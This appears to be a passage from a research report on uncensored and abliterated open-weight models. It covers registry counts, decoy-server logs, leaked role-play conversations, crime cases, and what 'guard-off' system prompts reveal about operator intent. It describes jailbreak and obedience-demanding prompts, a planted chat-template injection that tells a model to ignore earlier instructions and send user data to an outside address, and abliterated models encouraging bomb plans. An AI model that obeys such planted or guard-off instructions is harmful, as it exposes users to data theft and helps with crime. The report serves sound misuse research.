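NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (31 May 2026) reports over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published by the news site Transformer in November 2026, reports that more than 6,500 models were tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July.

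| Source | Data up to | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including general-purpose ones and compressed copies |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories found with terms for removed safeguards, plus "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | Originals, compressed copies and merges |
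| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with one of three tags |

The counts differ mostly because the sources include different kinds of models. Lin and colleagues count 11,598, but 8,647 of these are compressed copies. Excluding the copies leaves about 2,950 models, compared with about 4,000 in the later 10a Labs survey (3,471 originals plus merges). This comparison is rough because Lin and colleagues include general-purpose models and the 10a Labs survey starts in 2024.

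The totals in the two news articles cover different sets of tags, so they do not show how fast the registry grew between May and July. The tenfold increase since 2024 that NPR reported is more informative, though it probably includes copies. Lin and colleagues found only 548 models made by abliteration as late as July 2025, not counting compressed copies.

Uncensored models are a small part of the registry. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. The 12,182 models in the 10a Labs survey would be under 0.4% of these, although the survey leaves out uploads since March and the scan includes models that do not produce text. The scan also counted 226,310 repositories in GGUF, a format people commonly use to run models at home. If all 8,164 compressed copies in the survey were in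 GGUF and still online, they would make up 3.6% of those repositories.

The scan also found five packages with a hidden trojan and poisoned chat templates. One account had uploaded two of them as "uncensored" models. An operator who installs such a package may run someone else's instructions without having read them.

Publishers use tags such as "abliterated" to mark models with reduced refusals, and they may also state a purpose in the description. Stokel-Walker found several models marketed for offensive cybersecurity. The publishers of one say that it produced working keyloggers and ransomware in tests. Such a claim is stronger evidence of intended use than the tag, but the publishers may be exaggerating to attract users.

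### Why downloads are not deployments

*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), a blog post for the security company Alice, has the headline "Millions Download Dangerous LLMs", but the post itself refers to millions of downloads, not millions of people. Hugging Face's counter does not identify who downloads a model or record whether anyone runs it.

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site measures downloads by counting requests for certain files in each repository, by default a small configuration file. A request for information about the file counts as a download even if the requester never fetches the file. In GGUF repositories, every GGUF file counts. These repositories often contain several versions of a model at different levels of compression, so a person who copies the whole repository adds several downloads.

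Automated systems can inflate the download total further. Sokhansanj notes that using a model on new devices or fresh cloud machines adds repeated downloads. For example, a developer's test that starts a new cloud machine every hour and loads the same model each time would add 8,760 downloads in a year, although one person is using one model. Popular base models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 probably receive many such downloads, because developers use them in tests and to build new models.

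The totals can also go down. In a June 2026 Hugging Face forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user reported that the all-time count for Qwen3.5-4B had fallen by 1.7 million, or 8.6%, in five days. According to a reply, this was a known issue that the team was working on. A study that took its figures on a different day could therefore report a substantially different total.

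Download counts can also understate use. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, as Muah.AI may have done with Dolphin. People can also copy files between machines or get them from other registries. Hugging Face's count excludes installations from the Ollama library. This omission matters most, because 10a Labs found three times as many applications that mention Ollama as mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

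Large hosting services add little evidence of use. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many providers. He concludes that cloud hosting of uncensored models is rare, but one service is a narrow basis for that conclusion. Venice.ai sells access to several uncensored models through its own service.

Researchers could get better evidence of deployment by comparing the model lists on exposed hosts with the registry lists. A match would show that someone had installed a particular uncensored model on a server, but not what anyone had asked the model to do. For packages from Ollama's library, comparing digests would be safer than comparing names.

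## Records of use from decoy servers, leaked conversations and crime cases

Registries and server configurations show how people have set up models. Researchers have studied what people ask of those models by logging requests to decoy servers, reading conversations leaked by badly configured servers, and collecting reports of crimes. Published accounts often merge three groups that appear in these records. Operators run a server and write its system prompt. Intended users are the people the operators run it for, who may be only the operators themselves. Intruders use the server without permission.

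A decoy server has no intended users, so it records only intruders and the scanners that catalogue the internet. Leaked conversations mostly come from operators and their intended users. The best-documented attacks involve customers of commercial chatbots. A rate measured in one of these groups does not reliably predict the rate in the others.

### What strangers asked the Ollure decoys

The most detailed record of requests to fake Ollama servers comes from Ollure, the decoy that Elzer and colleagues built. They ran four copies for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. In each place, one copy gave fixed replies, while the other tracked what a visitor had done and could answer simple questions. The four copies logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses.

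About 79% of the interactions only asked which software or models the server had. Elzer and colleagues sorted the prompts that visitors sent to the models by type:

| Type of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 31,703 | 56.8% |
| Repeating or reversing a piece of text | 7,223 | 12.9% |
| Random strings and other short tests | 7,186 | 12.9% |
| Questions about the model or the server | 4,148 | 7.4% |
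| Greetings | 2,988 | 5.4% |
| General knowledge and creative writing | 2,008 | 3.6% |
| Coding | 51 | 0.1% |
| Toxic requests | 19 | 0.03% |
| Everything else | 493 | 0.9% |

Most of these prompts look like automated checks. If a script sends the question "what is 7 times 8" and gets back 56, its operator knows that something on the server can follow an instruction. There were 19 toxic requests, such as one for a methamphetamine recipe, or about one in every 2,900 prompts. They contained at most nine different texts. Fifteen of them came through the chat interface, where they made up 0.5% of requests.

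The same decoys received 501 requests to download abliterated models, 13% of all download requests. Someone who downloads a model that seldom refuses presumably has a use for it, so the small number of toxic prompts is surprising, and Elzer and colleagues remark on the gap. It may be partly because very few people were involved. Only 45 addresses sent download requests, and the 501 requests named eight abliterated models, so a few scripts could have produced them all. Some senders may have been testing whether the server would accept a download.

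### System prompts that strangers sent or planted

The 172 system prompts that visitors sent to Ollure's "generate" interface told the model to imitate Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, and none told it to stop refusing. Intruders who wanted fewer refusals seem to have looked for different weights instead. Elzer and colleagues do not explain the impersonation. The visitors may have been testing whether the model obeys a system prompt, or trying to pass off a small model as an expensive one when reselling access.

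Other visitors tried to leave instructions behind. In 27 requests to create a model, they embedded what Elzer and colleagues call "begware", a message in which the sender claims to have found a flaw in the system and asks for a bitcoin donation. On a real server, anyone who later used that model might have seen the message. Another 29 creation requests reused the name of an official model, which could lead people to use an altered version without noticing.

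Five requests contained long prompts, in English and Russian, meant to install a character called Drakonchik, an AI "with a soul" that recruits students and researchers for a supposed AI institute. Elzer and colleagues interpret the character partly as an attempt to get around safeguards, but the text they publish is mainly a recruitment pitch, with no instruction to answer harmful requests.

One visitor used the chat template instead of the system prompt. The template would have added an instruction to every user's message, telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and send the user's data to an outside address. The address was a placeholder of the kind found in documentation, so this was probably a test.

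### What a decoy without a model fails to draw out

Ollure has no language model behind it, so it can at best do sums, repeat phrases and recognise common questions. A visitor who asks it for a phishing email gets a useless reply and has little reason to continue. The logs therefore contain many opening tests but few longer exchanges. Cisco's experiments showed that users often get past a model's refusals in these longer exchanges.

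Ollure also never refuses a request on safety grounds. On a real server, a person might send a guard-off prompt only after the model refused a plain request, and the decoy gives nobody that reason to send one. The absence of guard-off prompts among the 172 is therefore weak evidence about what intruders would send to a working model.

More realistic replies may change what visitors do. The two responsive copies received 3,653 download requests, compared with 179 for the two simple ones. But nearly all the difference came from the responsive copy in Frankfurt, which received 3,593 requests from 32 addresses, while the simple copy there received 144 from 29. A few persistent visitors could explain this gap. Elzer and colleagues suggest that future decoys might generate replies with a small language model.

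The record can look different when a real model answers, as an earlier experiment shows. *When AI Gets Hijacked*, by the security firm Permiso, describes a decoy on Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models hosted by Amazon. Permiso deliberately left an access key in a public file on GitHub and recorded every prompt and reply. According to SC Media, strangers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later.

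The intruder got more than 75,000 replies from the models in two days. Almost all the exchanges were sexual, and some involved child sexual abuse, according to Permiso's findings as quoted in Slashdot's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots*. The intruder was running a role-play service and used common jailbreak techniques to make the models accept content they would normally block. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that Permiso suspected a link to a particular character-chat site but was not certain who was responsible.

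The person who stole access from Permiso was therefore also an operator with customers. Those customers wrote the sexual messages and may not have known whose account was paying for the replies. If Permiso had attributed all 75,000 exchanges to "attackers", it would have hidden the most useful finding, that one intruder can bring in the traffic of an entire service.

Permiso's decoy record shows that Ollure's low count of toxic prompts does not represent how intruders behave in general. However, the decoy offered closed models, so the record does not show how people use open-weight ones. A short trial would have missed almost all of the activity, because the heavy use started so late.

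### Intruders who want computing power

Many intruders seem to want free computing more than a model without refusals. *LLMjacking* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a researcher disguised a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, as a powerful AI server. Shodan listed it within three hours, and it received 113,000 requests in a month. About 23% of the traffic consisted of attempts to discover or exploit its AI functions. Visitors used it to analyse technical documents, process social-media data and write erotic novels. A model with ordinary safeguards would do the first two but might refuse parts of the third.

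Some visitors wanted to use the models for hacking. Sysdig, a cloud-security firm, observed an intruder on 12 June 2026 using an exposed model to drive an automated hacking tool. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes similar attempts to use decoys. One visitor checked which models a server offered, then sent it a set of tools for breaking into networks and cloud systems. The visitor gave the model no target, and Zenity Labs concludes that the visitor was testing the set-up. Another visitor connected a coding agent to a decoy and gave the model the role of a web auditor.

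A count of toxic prompts could miss such requests. A list of network tools and an instruction to audit a website may look like ordinary security work, and whether it is depends on who owns the website. In the experiments on stated purpose, models complied more often when a request came with a legitimate-sounding reason, so an intruder who gives the model a plausible job description may not need to tell it that its safety rules are void.

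### Scanning campaigns and resold access

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. It called all of them attacks but identified two campaigns that probably came from very different sources.

In one campaign, visitors tried to reveal a vulnerability by making servers contact outside addresses, partly by asking Ollama to download a model from an address the visitors controlled. The attempts came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, but 99% had the same technical fingerprint, which suggests shared software. GreyNoise thinks the visitors were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, but says the scale and the Christmas timing suggest some were pushing the limits of acceptable research.

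In the other campaign, two addresses produced 80,469 sessions, or 88% of the total, in 11 days starting on 28 December 2025. They tested more than 73 model names, looking for badly configured proxy servers that would forward requests to commercial services such as OpenAI's. The prompts were harmless, including "hi", a question about the number of US states and another about how often a letter occurs in "strawberry". GreyNoise suggests that the sender wanted to identify the models without triggering alarms.

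GreyNoise attributes this campaign to a professional threat actor compiling a list of targets. Its main evidence is that both addresses had long histories of attempts to exploit other software, covering more than 200 vulnerabilities. This history makes an innocent survey unlikely, but it doesn't show what the sender would have asked a model after getting access or whether the sender cared about refusals.

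One possible use was resale. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a chain they traced at Pillar Security, which starts with bots looking for exposed AI servers. Two to eight hours later, on average, machines linked to a marketplace called silver.inc test what the servers can do. The marketplace then sells access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

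The two investigations may have recorded some of the same activity. One of the two addresses GreyNoise reported, which accounted for 30,514 sessions, falls within a block of 256 addresses that Cohen and Fogel link to silver.inc, and the dates overlap. The block belongs to a hosting company, so the activity could also have come from two unrelated customers.

Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 sessions, which a longer report by Cohen and Fogel (2026) attributes to several threat actors over 40 days. The total therefore covers more than the resale operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other tools.

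The logs also do not show what buyers of resold access wanted. A buyer of cheap access might be writing software, running a role-play site or planning fraud. Cohen and Fogel document how the sellers found and tested servers, but not what the buyers asked. Their evidence supports a profit motive for the sellers, who could make money from ordinary requests.

### Conversations leaked by llama.cpp servers

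Leaks from real servers come closer to showing what operators and their intended users do. In March 2025, UpGuard (2025) looked for public servers running llama.cpp and found about 400 at any given time. The software has an optional debugging page that shows the text users have sent to the model. Its documentation advises against enabling this page on servers in real use, but on 117 servers the page was publicly accessible.

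Most of the 117 servers were hardly in use. Fifty showed a stock question about the uncertainty principle, and 44 had no recorded prompt. A few had other material that looked like testing, such as quiz questions or analyses of software flaws. Three (2.6%) had very long prompts for erotic role-play, and each of these ran a different open-weight model (Midnight-Rose-70B, magnum-72b and L3.3-Nevoria-R1-70b).

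UpGuard read the debugging pages of the two busiest servers once a minute for 24 hours, without sending any prompts of its own. After removing duplicates, it had 952 messages, or about 40 an hour. It grouped them by their first 100 characters, assuming these came from the system prompt that sets up each story, and found 108 scenarios, one of which had 150 messages. Five scenarios, or 4.6%, involved children, some as young as seven.

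These records are better evidence of use than a stored prompt or a download, because they contain messages from people who were using a model. But they cover one day on two servers, which UpGuard chose because they were active. Checking once a minute also misses any message that another replaces before the next check. Counting scenarios by their opening text would merge two stories that begin the same way, or split one if someone edited its first line. The 4.6% is a share of scenarios, and UpGuard does not report how many messages or people those five involved.

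WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) reports that UpGuard's research director, Greg Pollock, could not identify the services involved but thought they were probably small and might belong to individuals. The messages were in at least five languages, which suggests more than one user, though a single person could have written in several. Some characters seemed to have appeared on multiple companion sites that let users upload their own.

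One leaked system prompt quoted by WIRED sets up an endless role-play between a named user and several characters. It describes the characters' bodies and preferences, states that all are over 18, and instructs the model to respond naturally and build up intimate scenes slowly. The quoted parts never mention safety rules, so a scan for wording that turns off safeguards would miss such a prompt, even though its purpose is plain to a reader. UpGuard did not test whether the three models still had their trained refusals, so it is unclear whether the operators needed such wording.

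### Shares of use on a large hosting service

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader picture of how people use open-weight models, based on more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of those tokens. Role-play made up about 52% of open-weight traffic, and programming another 15% to 20%. For open-weight models from China, role-play made up about 33%, less than programming and technology combined.

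Aubakirova and colleagues worked with totals from OpenRouter and never saw the conversations. OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts and replies through a Google classifier, which assigned each prompt a subject based on at most its first 1,000 characters. The sample came from customers who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices, and consistent labels existed only from May 2025.

Across open and closed models together, nearly 60% of role-play tokens were labelled as role-playing games, 15.6% as writers' resources, and 15.4% as adult content. If the adult share were the same for open-weight models, adult role-play would make up about 8% of their traffic (0.52 × 0.154). The real figure could be much higher, because the first 1,000 characters of a role-play may only describe a character, so a story that becomes sexual later could still be labelled as a game.

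Counting tokens also makes long conversations look more common than they are. A chat program usually sends the whole conversation again with each new message. If each exchange adds 300 tokens, a conversation of 50 exchanges uses

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 382,500 tokens

Fifty separate questions of the same length would use 15,000. One devoted role-player can therefore count for as much in the data as 25 people who each ask 50 unrelated questions. Programming sessions can be long too, so comparing role-play with programming may be fairer.

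Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open-weight models for role-play because content filters restrict these models less. Price is another possible reason, since role-play is among the cheap, high-volume uses in their data. Role-play is also common on closed models, which handled 42% of role-play traffic in the most recent weeks of the study.

Role-play on OpenRouter does not depend on uncensored models, since Sokhansanj found almost none there. DeepSeek's models handled more open-weight traffic than any other developer's, and role-play and casual chat often made up over two thirds of their use. In the persona experiments, DeepSeek-V3 refused nearly all plainly harmful requests when it had no persona. So most role-play on OpenRouter probably ran on models with some trained refusals, with character prompts supplied by the applications. It is unknown how many of those prompts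 also included instructions to drop safeguards.

The study has no category for fraud, malware or other harmful requests, so it would probably count a request for ransomware as programming. It also excludes models that people run on their own machines, which people with something to hide have the most reason to use. Aubakirova and colleagues note that the models people most often host themselves are small, and exposed Ollama servers mostly run small models.

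The leaks UpGuard reported and the OpenRouter figures both show that role-play is a major use of open-weight models and that some of it is sexual. Much of the sexual role-play is fiction for adults and is legal, but some of UpGuard's material concerned the sexual abuse of children.

### Attacks and criminal services

Crime reports cover people whose harmful purpose is known, but they seldom give enough detail to identify a system prompt. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, according to a notice from Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The notice does not separate cases involving open-weight models from those involving closed ones, and a link to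 a death does not mean that the attack would have failed without AI.

GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes three cases from 2025. A man used generative AI to help plan an explosion in Las Vegas in which he died by suicide. A 16-year-old used AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. In New York, a man arrested for throwing an explosive device onto subway tracks claimed to have used AI to help make it. GNET says it is difficult to tell how much AI contributed to any of these cases.

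In another case, the attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan a shooting. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* reports that OpenAI did not alert local police, despite recommendations from its safety team. ChatGPT is a closed service, and none of these descriptions mentions an open-weight model or a guard-off prompt.

That absence is less reassuring than it looks, because providers of closed services help create the record. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026) reports that OpenAI flagged a former bank analyst's threats to kill his ex-girlfriend, and that a referral to the FBI led to his arrest. If he had typed the same words into a model on his own computer, no provider would have seen them. Police might still have found them, but only after suspecting him for some other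 reason.

The effect on case counts could be large. Suppose 100 attackers use closed services and 20 run open-weight models at home, and investigators discover the AI use of half the first group but only a tenth of the second. The public record would contain 50 cases with closed models and two with open-weight ones. Open-weight models would account for about 4% of known cases but 17% of actual ones.

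Growth in the number of cases is also hard to interpret. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, report a sharp rise that year. More attackers may have sought help from AI, but chatbots had also become common in everyday life, and police may have learned to look for chat histories.

Criminal services are more relevant to guard-off prompts, but their advertising does not reliably show which models they run. Kriminal.ai promised its customers "no filters, no guardrails". *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) reports that the research group ThreatDown found it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, a closed model. Researchers therefore need technical evidence before they count a service as a use of open-weight models. That includes services sold on hacking forums, such as Luciferus, which Markovic (2026)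 describes in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* as capable of generating malware.

The best-documented case is a criminal chatbot that The Record traced to a system prompt on Mixtral, an open-weight model. The seller operated the chatbot, and its intended users were paying customers. There is no public record of what those customers asked or whether the answers helped them commit a crime.

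## What a guard-off prompt says about its operator's intent

Logs and crime reports seldom link a system prompt to a known person, so judgements about who runs guard-off prompts, and why, have to start from the wording. SentinelLABS calls the prompts on the 201 hosts in its study "explicit intent signals", and infers from their standard wording that they follow a repeatable pattern and are not isolated experiments.

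A guard-off prompt is good evidence that its operator meant to reduce refusals. Ollama's system field is empty unless somebody fills it, and such a prompt has hardly any other use. Unlike leaving a port open, writing a paragraph that orders a model to disregard the law cannot happen by accident. Someone also has to build a model from that text and keep it on the server. If the same wording appears on many hosts, a working method is circulating and can reach people who could not have written it themselves. 10a Labs likewise calls the removal of safeguards in applications "a deliberate design choice".

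The wording of a guard-off prompt shows only that whoever wrote it wanted the model to stop refusing. The operator may be someone else, and their purpose may be to defraud people or to write a crime novel. A popular prompt that the operator pasted in reveals less about them than one they wrote themselves, such as instructions for getting past a bank's fraud checks. A repeated pattern across deployments can also come from a hundred hobbyists who followed the same tutorial and are each still experimenting.

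### Prompts that come with a download

An operator may never have read a system prompt that came with a downloaded model. Ollama's library page for a package shows its stored system prompt, if there is one, so anyone can check whether the popular uncensored models come with one.

The official packages of Dolphin, the uncensored model family that 10a Labs found in 30% of applications, store a harmless prompt. In Ollama's *dolphin-mixtral:v2.5*, *dolphin-mixtral:8x22b* and *dolphin-mistral:7b-v2.6-q3_K_M*, it is the same single line, which introduces the model as Dolphin, a helpful AI assistant. Users have downloaded the Dolphin Mixtral packages at least 472,900 times and the Dolphin Mistral ones 664,100 times, so the line must be on many machines whose owners never chose it.

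Other popular packages store no system prompt. Ollama lists none for Llama 2 Uncensored, which has 2.6 million pulls. It also lists none for two abliterated models by the producer huihui-ai: a version of Qwen3 with 188,600 pulls and a version of Qwen3.6 with 100,100.

Some packages in the part of the library where any user can publish have a stored guard-off prompt, but the known examples are obscure. Dwark-V1-Chat-Pro, for which Ollama shows 18 pulls, has a long prompt that rules out refusals for one category of harmful content after another. The prompt dates the model's knowledge to the end of January 2026, the month SentinelLABS published its results, so this package cannot have contributed to the count. A user called nu11secur1ty offers two "uncensored" models for offensive security, both with stored prompts. Ollama shows 538 pulls for one, whose prompt requires any answer about exploits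 to begin with a warning that the information is for authorised testing. It shows 1,743 pulls for the other, whose prompt lists the exploit collections the model can draw on.

Inherited defaults are therefore a poor explanation for guard-off prompts on hosts that run the best-known uncensored packages. Someone must have added the text to those hosts later, which supports SentinelLABS's interpretation. Inherited defaults are harder to rule out on the other hosts, because a single community package with a few thousand pulls could account for all 201 cases.

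The word "uncensored" in a prompt is also weaker evidence of intent than it may seem. Ecosyste.ms' *dolphin-system-messages* shows that the default prompt in the Dolphin project's public collection is 14 tokens long and describes the assistant as uncensored, but gives no instruction about refusals. SentinelLABS says its templates explicitly remove safeguards, so it presumably did not count prompts like this one, but this can't be confirmed because its matching rule is unpublished.

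### A text that spread by copying

Tutorials are a likelier source of standard wording. Eric Hartford, who created Dolphin, wrote one of the most copied guard-off prompts in December 2023. In *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, he explains that he wanted to maximise the "uncensored effect" of a new model and drew on research and tweets he had read. In the prompt, he demands complete obedience regardless of ethics or legality, promises the model a cash tip for complying, and threatens harm to kittens if it refuses. He published a complete Modelfile containing the prompt, with the commands to install it. He demonstrated the result by asking how to make oneself unappealing at a party.

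Copies of Hartford's text soon appeared on Open WebUI's community site, where users share ready-made settings called presets. jamest's *dolphin-mistral:7b-v2.8*, which has more than 2,500 downloads, reuses the text and adds a request about the style of the replies. *microsoft phi-2 (dolphin version)* (c00100011, 2024) gives the assistant a slightly different name and otherwise keeps the opening almost word for word. In a Modelfile posted on GitHub that January, zaidmukaddam invented a new character, told it never to mention being an AI, and kept the central demand for compliance. Open WebUI also lists several "Dolphinized" presets with a "paraphrased and improved" system prompt. In one ranking on the site, Open WebUI put a Dolphin model "with a special system prompt" first.

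A clustering program would probably group the first two copies with the original, might include the third, and could easily miss a paraphrase. Nobody outside the research team knows whether Hartford's text is among the templates SentinelLABS found, but his text shows how unconnected people can end up using the same wording.

Many of these people were trying to fix a model that still refused. A reader of Hartford's tutorial complained that Dolphin would not explain how to kill someone and get away with it, which he said he had asked only as a test. Hartford replied that he had removed refusals from the training data, but that the base model still had its own opinions and the system prompt was necessary. The model card for the next version, Hugging Face's *Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral 8x7b*, warns that users may need to "encourage it in the system prompt". A user in the Hugging Face discussion *Is this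 really uncensored* recommends pasting in Hartford's prompt or writing a similar one.

The advice is still given for models newer than those it was written for. *How to Run Uncensored AI Locally* (2025), a blog tutorial, gives a shorter guard-off prompt for a later Dolphin model under the heading "Max Uncensored Mode", though it explains that the model is already uncensored. The developer of Hugging Face's *JOSIEFIED Model Family* recommends a system prompt even for a model that has been abliterated and further trained.

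An operator who copies a tutorial is still acting deliberately and wants fewer refusals, but choosing an uncensored model already showed that, so the prompt adds little. The prompt is more informative on an ordinary Llama or Qwen model, where it is the operator's only visible attempt to remove the safeguards. SentinelLABS could separate the two cases by reporting which models had the prompts.

### Ordinary reasons for wanting fewer refusals

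Some operators are annoyed when a model refuses harmless questions. Ollama's *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* compares Llama 2 with an uncensored version on everyday requests, including how to make the painkiller Tylenol. Llama 2 responded with warnings about illegal manufacture and advice to see a doctor. The uncensored version answered, but named paracetamol as an ingredient of acetaminophen, although they are the same substance.

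Other operators want to write fiction. The model card for Hugging Face's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* explains how to set a character and a mood, then supplies the guard-off prompt that its developers used to make the model as uncensored as possible. That prompt covers every kind of request, so a novelist who copies it to write a violent scene also instructs the model to help with fraud and weapons, even if they have no interest in either. The breadth of a stock prompt is therefore poor evidence of what its user wants.

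The most alarming prompts come from security work. Sarkar's *ai pentesting* shows how to export Dolphin's Modelfile and add a line that casts the model as a criminal hacker. The stated purpose is penetration testing, in which a system's owner authorises someone to try to break in. Open WebUI's *Blackhat Hacker* uses a similar character, which its description presents as a simulated adversary for training defenders. The description also mentions compliance with security standards.

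The intent behind the preset that nicluckie offers in *Hal* is harder to determine. It advertises malware creation to "Red/Blue team" users, people who play the attackers and defenders in a security exercise. Its system prompt tells the assistant to warn users of dangers and get their consent, but also to hide their physical location. A hired tester and a thief could both use the preset unchanged. Only the tester would have permission from the target's owner, and a prompt cannot prove that permission exists, even if it mentions it.

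People who state harmful aims use the same tools. NPR reports that someone on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. In the same story, Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, says cybersecurity research and catching criminals are legitimate uses of models without safeguards. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, adds that police may use them to simulate attacks.

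### What developers of uncensored models argue

Three of the four reasons Hartford gives for removing refusals in *Uncensored Models* concern culture, use and ownership. Many open models had learned from ChatGPT's answers and so, he argues, absorbed OpenAI's choices about what to refuse, along with a liberal American outlook. He thinks every group, including Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims, should have its own models. He also wants models that can help with novels about evil people, erotic role-play and questions asked out of curiosity, since knowing how a bomb works is different from building one. Finally, he thinks his computer should do what he wants, like his knife or his car.

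The fourth reason, which he calls composability, is that anyone who wants to give a model their own values needs a base without someone else's. A guard-off prompt doesn't fit this argument well, because it adds no values to the base and only tells the model to obey. The sample prompt on the Hugging Face card for *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* restricts the model to the programming language Go, which better illustrates an owner setting their own rules.

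One reader asked Hartford in the comments how he could identify biased answers to delete without introducing his own bias. That is a fair objection to the cultural argument, though it applies less to deleting plain refusals. Another reader dismissed all his reasons as an excuse for erotic role-play, which Hartford had openly listed as a legitimate use.

The newsletter Interconnects makes a more practical criticism. It cites one of Hartford's models as a release labelled as a demonstration that can produce harmful output, and predicts that people will deploy such models anyway once they are capable enough. It proposes adding tests of bias, fairness or alignment to the rankings that developers compete in. Its prediction about deployment has held up fairly well. On the page for the abliterated Qwen3, huihui-ai recommends research use and advises against public-facing products, yet 10a Labs found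 109 GitHub applications that use huihui-ai's models.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told NPR that models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that criminal use follows from that. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and fears that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would entrench their power. In the same story, Hunter describes abliterated models that responded to bomb plans with cheerful encouragement. His experience is a good reply to the search-engine comparison, because a search engine can supply bomb-making instructions but does not praise the person looking for them. Hunter worries about the effect of such encouragement on someone with no other social contact.

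Both developers make a stronger case for private use than for public servers. Hartford calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions. The Hugging Face card for an earlier model, *dolphin 2.2 70b*, advises users to add their own "alignment layer" before offering the model as a service. An operator who knowingly serves the public with a guard-off prompt is ignoring that advice, but one who opened the port by accident may have wanted only the private use that Hartford defends.

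### Prompts that the operator did not install

Strangers may have planted some of the prompts. But Elzer and colleagues logged 121 attempts to create models on their decoys, and many of these would probably have failed on a real server. In 62 of them, the visitor asked to build the new model from one called "nonexistent", and only 44 named a legitimate model. The planted texts they describe include the requests for bitcoin and the Drakonchik prompts, which gave the model a task in a fantasy setting, but none is a clear example of a guard-off prompt.

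An intruder has little reason to plant a guard-off prompt on someone else's server, since sending it with each request or downloading an uncensored model works just as well. An intruder who resells access might still store the prompt so that customers get a compliant model without extra work. Planted prompts probably account for few of the 201 hosts, although one intruder with a script could raise that number by writing the same text to hundreds of servers. Their configurations would look exactly like the standardised ones that SentinelLABS interprets as a sign of intent.

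The modification times that Ollama returns could help show whether a single outsider put identical guard-off prompts on unrelated servers. That would be the most likely explanation if the models with those prompts appeared within a few minutes of each other. Dates spread over many months would better fit operators copying the prompt from a tutorial.

If the host is a decoy and the prompt is bait, the owner intends to study intruders, but researchers scanning the host usually cannot ask the owner. SentinelLABS acknowledges that investigators can often observe activity on these hosts without being able to identify who is responsible.

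### Removing refusals, doing harm and serving others

A guard-off prompt that the operator installed is direct evidence only that the operator wanted to remove refusals. Intent to do harm or to provide a service to others needs separate evidence, because any of these three aims can occur without the other two. For example, a fraudster may run a model that nobody else uses, and a role-play site may serve legal fiction to thousands of people.

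| Evidence | What it could support | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Edited wording, such as an added instruction to imitate a bank's messages | Harm, because the operator had a particular task in mind | A company may use the same instruction to train staff against phishing |
| Paired tools, such as a program that sends the model's messages to a list of strangers | Harm, or at least use beyond casual testing | Security testers use many of the same tools as criminals, and Ollama lists tool support even when no tool is connected |
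| Persistence, such as months online with the same model loaded | Service to others, or regular private use | A forgotten machine can also stay online |
| Advertising that leads to the server | Service to others, and harm if the seller offers help with crime | Sellers exaggerate, and some resell a different model |
| Logs of requests and replies | Any of the three, since they show what people asked for | On an open server, the requests may come from strangers |

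The content of an edit is better evidence of the operator's intent than the fact that someone made one. jamest's addition concerned style and zaidmukaddam's mainly concerned personality, so neither suggests a crime, as an added list of targets would.

Persistence is the easiest of these to measure from outside. SentinelLABS found about 5,000 highly capable hosts with an average uptime of 87%, and reports that servers at small cloud companies tend to stay online and keep models running. Machines on home and telecom networks hold more models on average but run them less often. SentinelLABS does not say how many of the 201 hosts belong to either group. If most were among the 5,000, the case for regular use would be much stronger.

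Public exposure alone is weak evidence that an operator meant to serve other people. The instructions for Hugging Face's *llama3.2 1b 2025 uncensored v2* include a command that starts a server listening on all network addresses, followed by a sample request for the capital of France. Someone who pastes in that command on a machine without a firewall makes an uncensored model publicly accessible, perhaps without noticing.

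### How far the prompt should change an estimate

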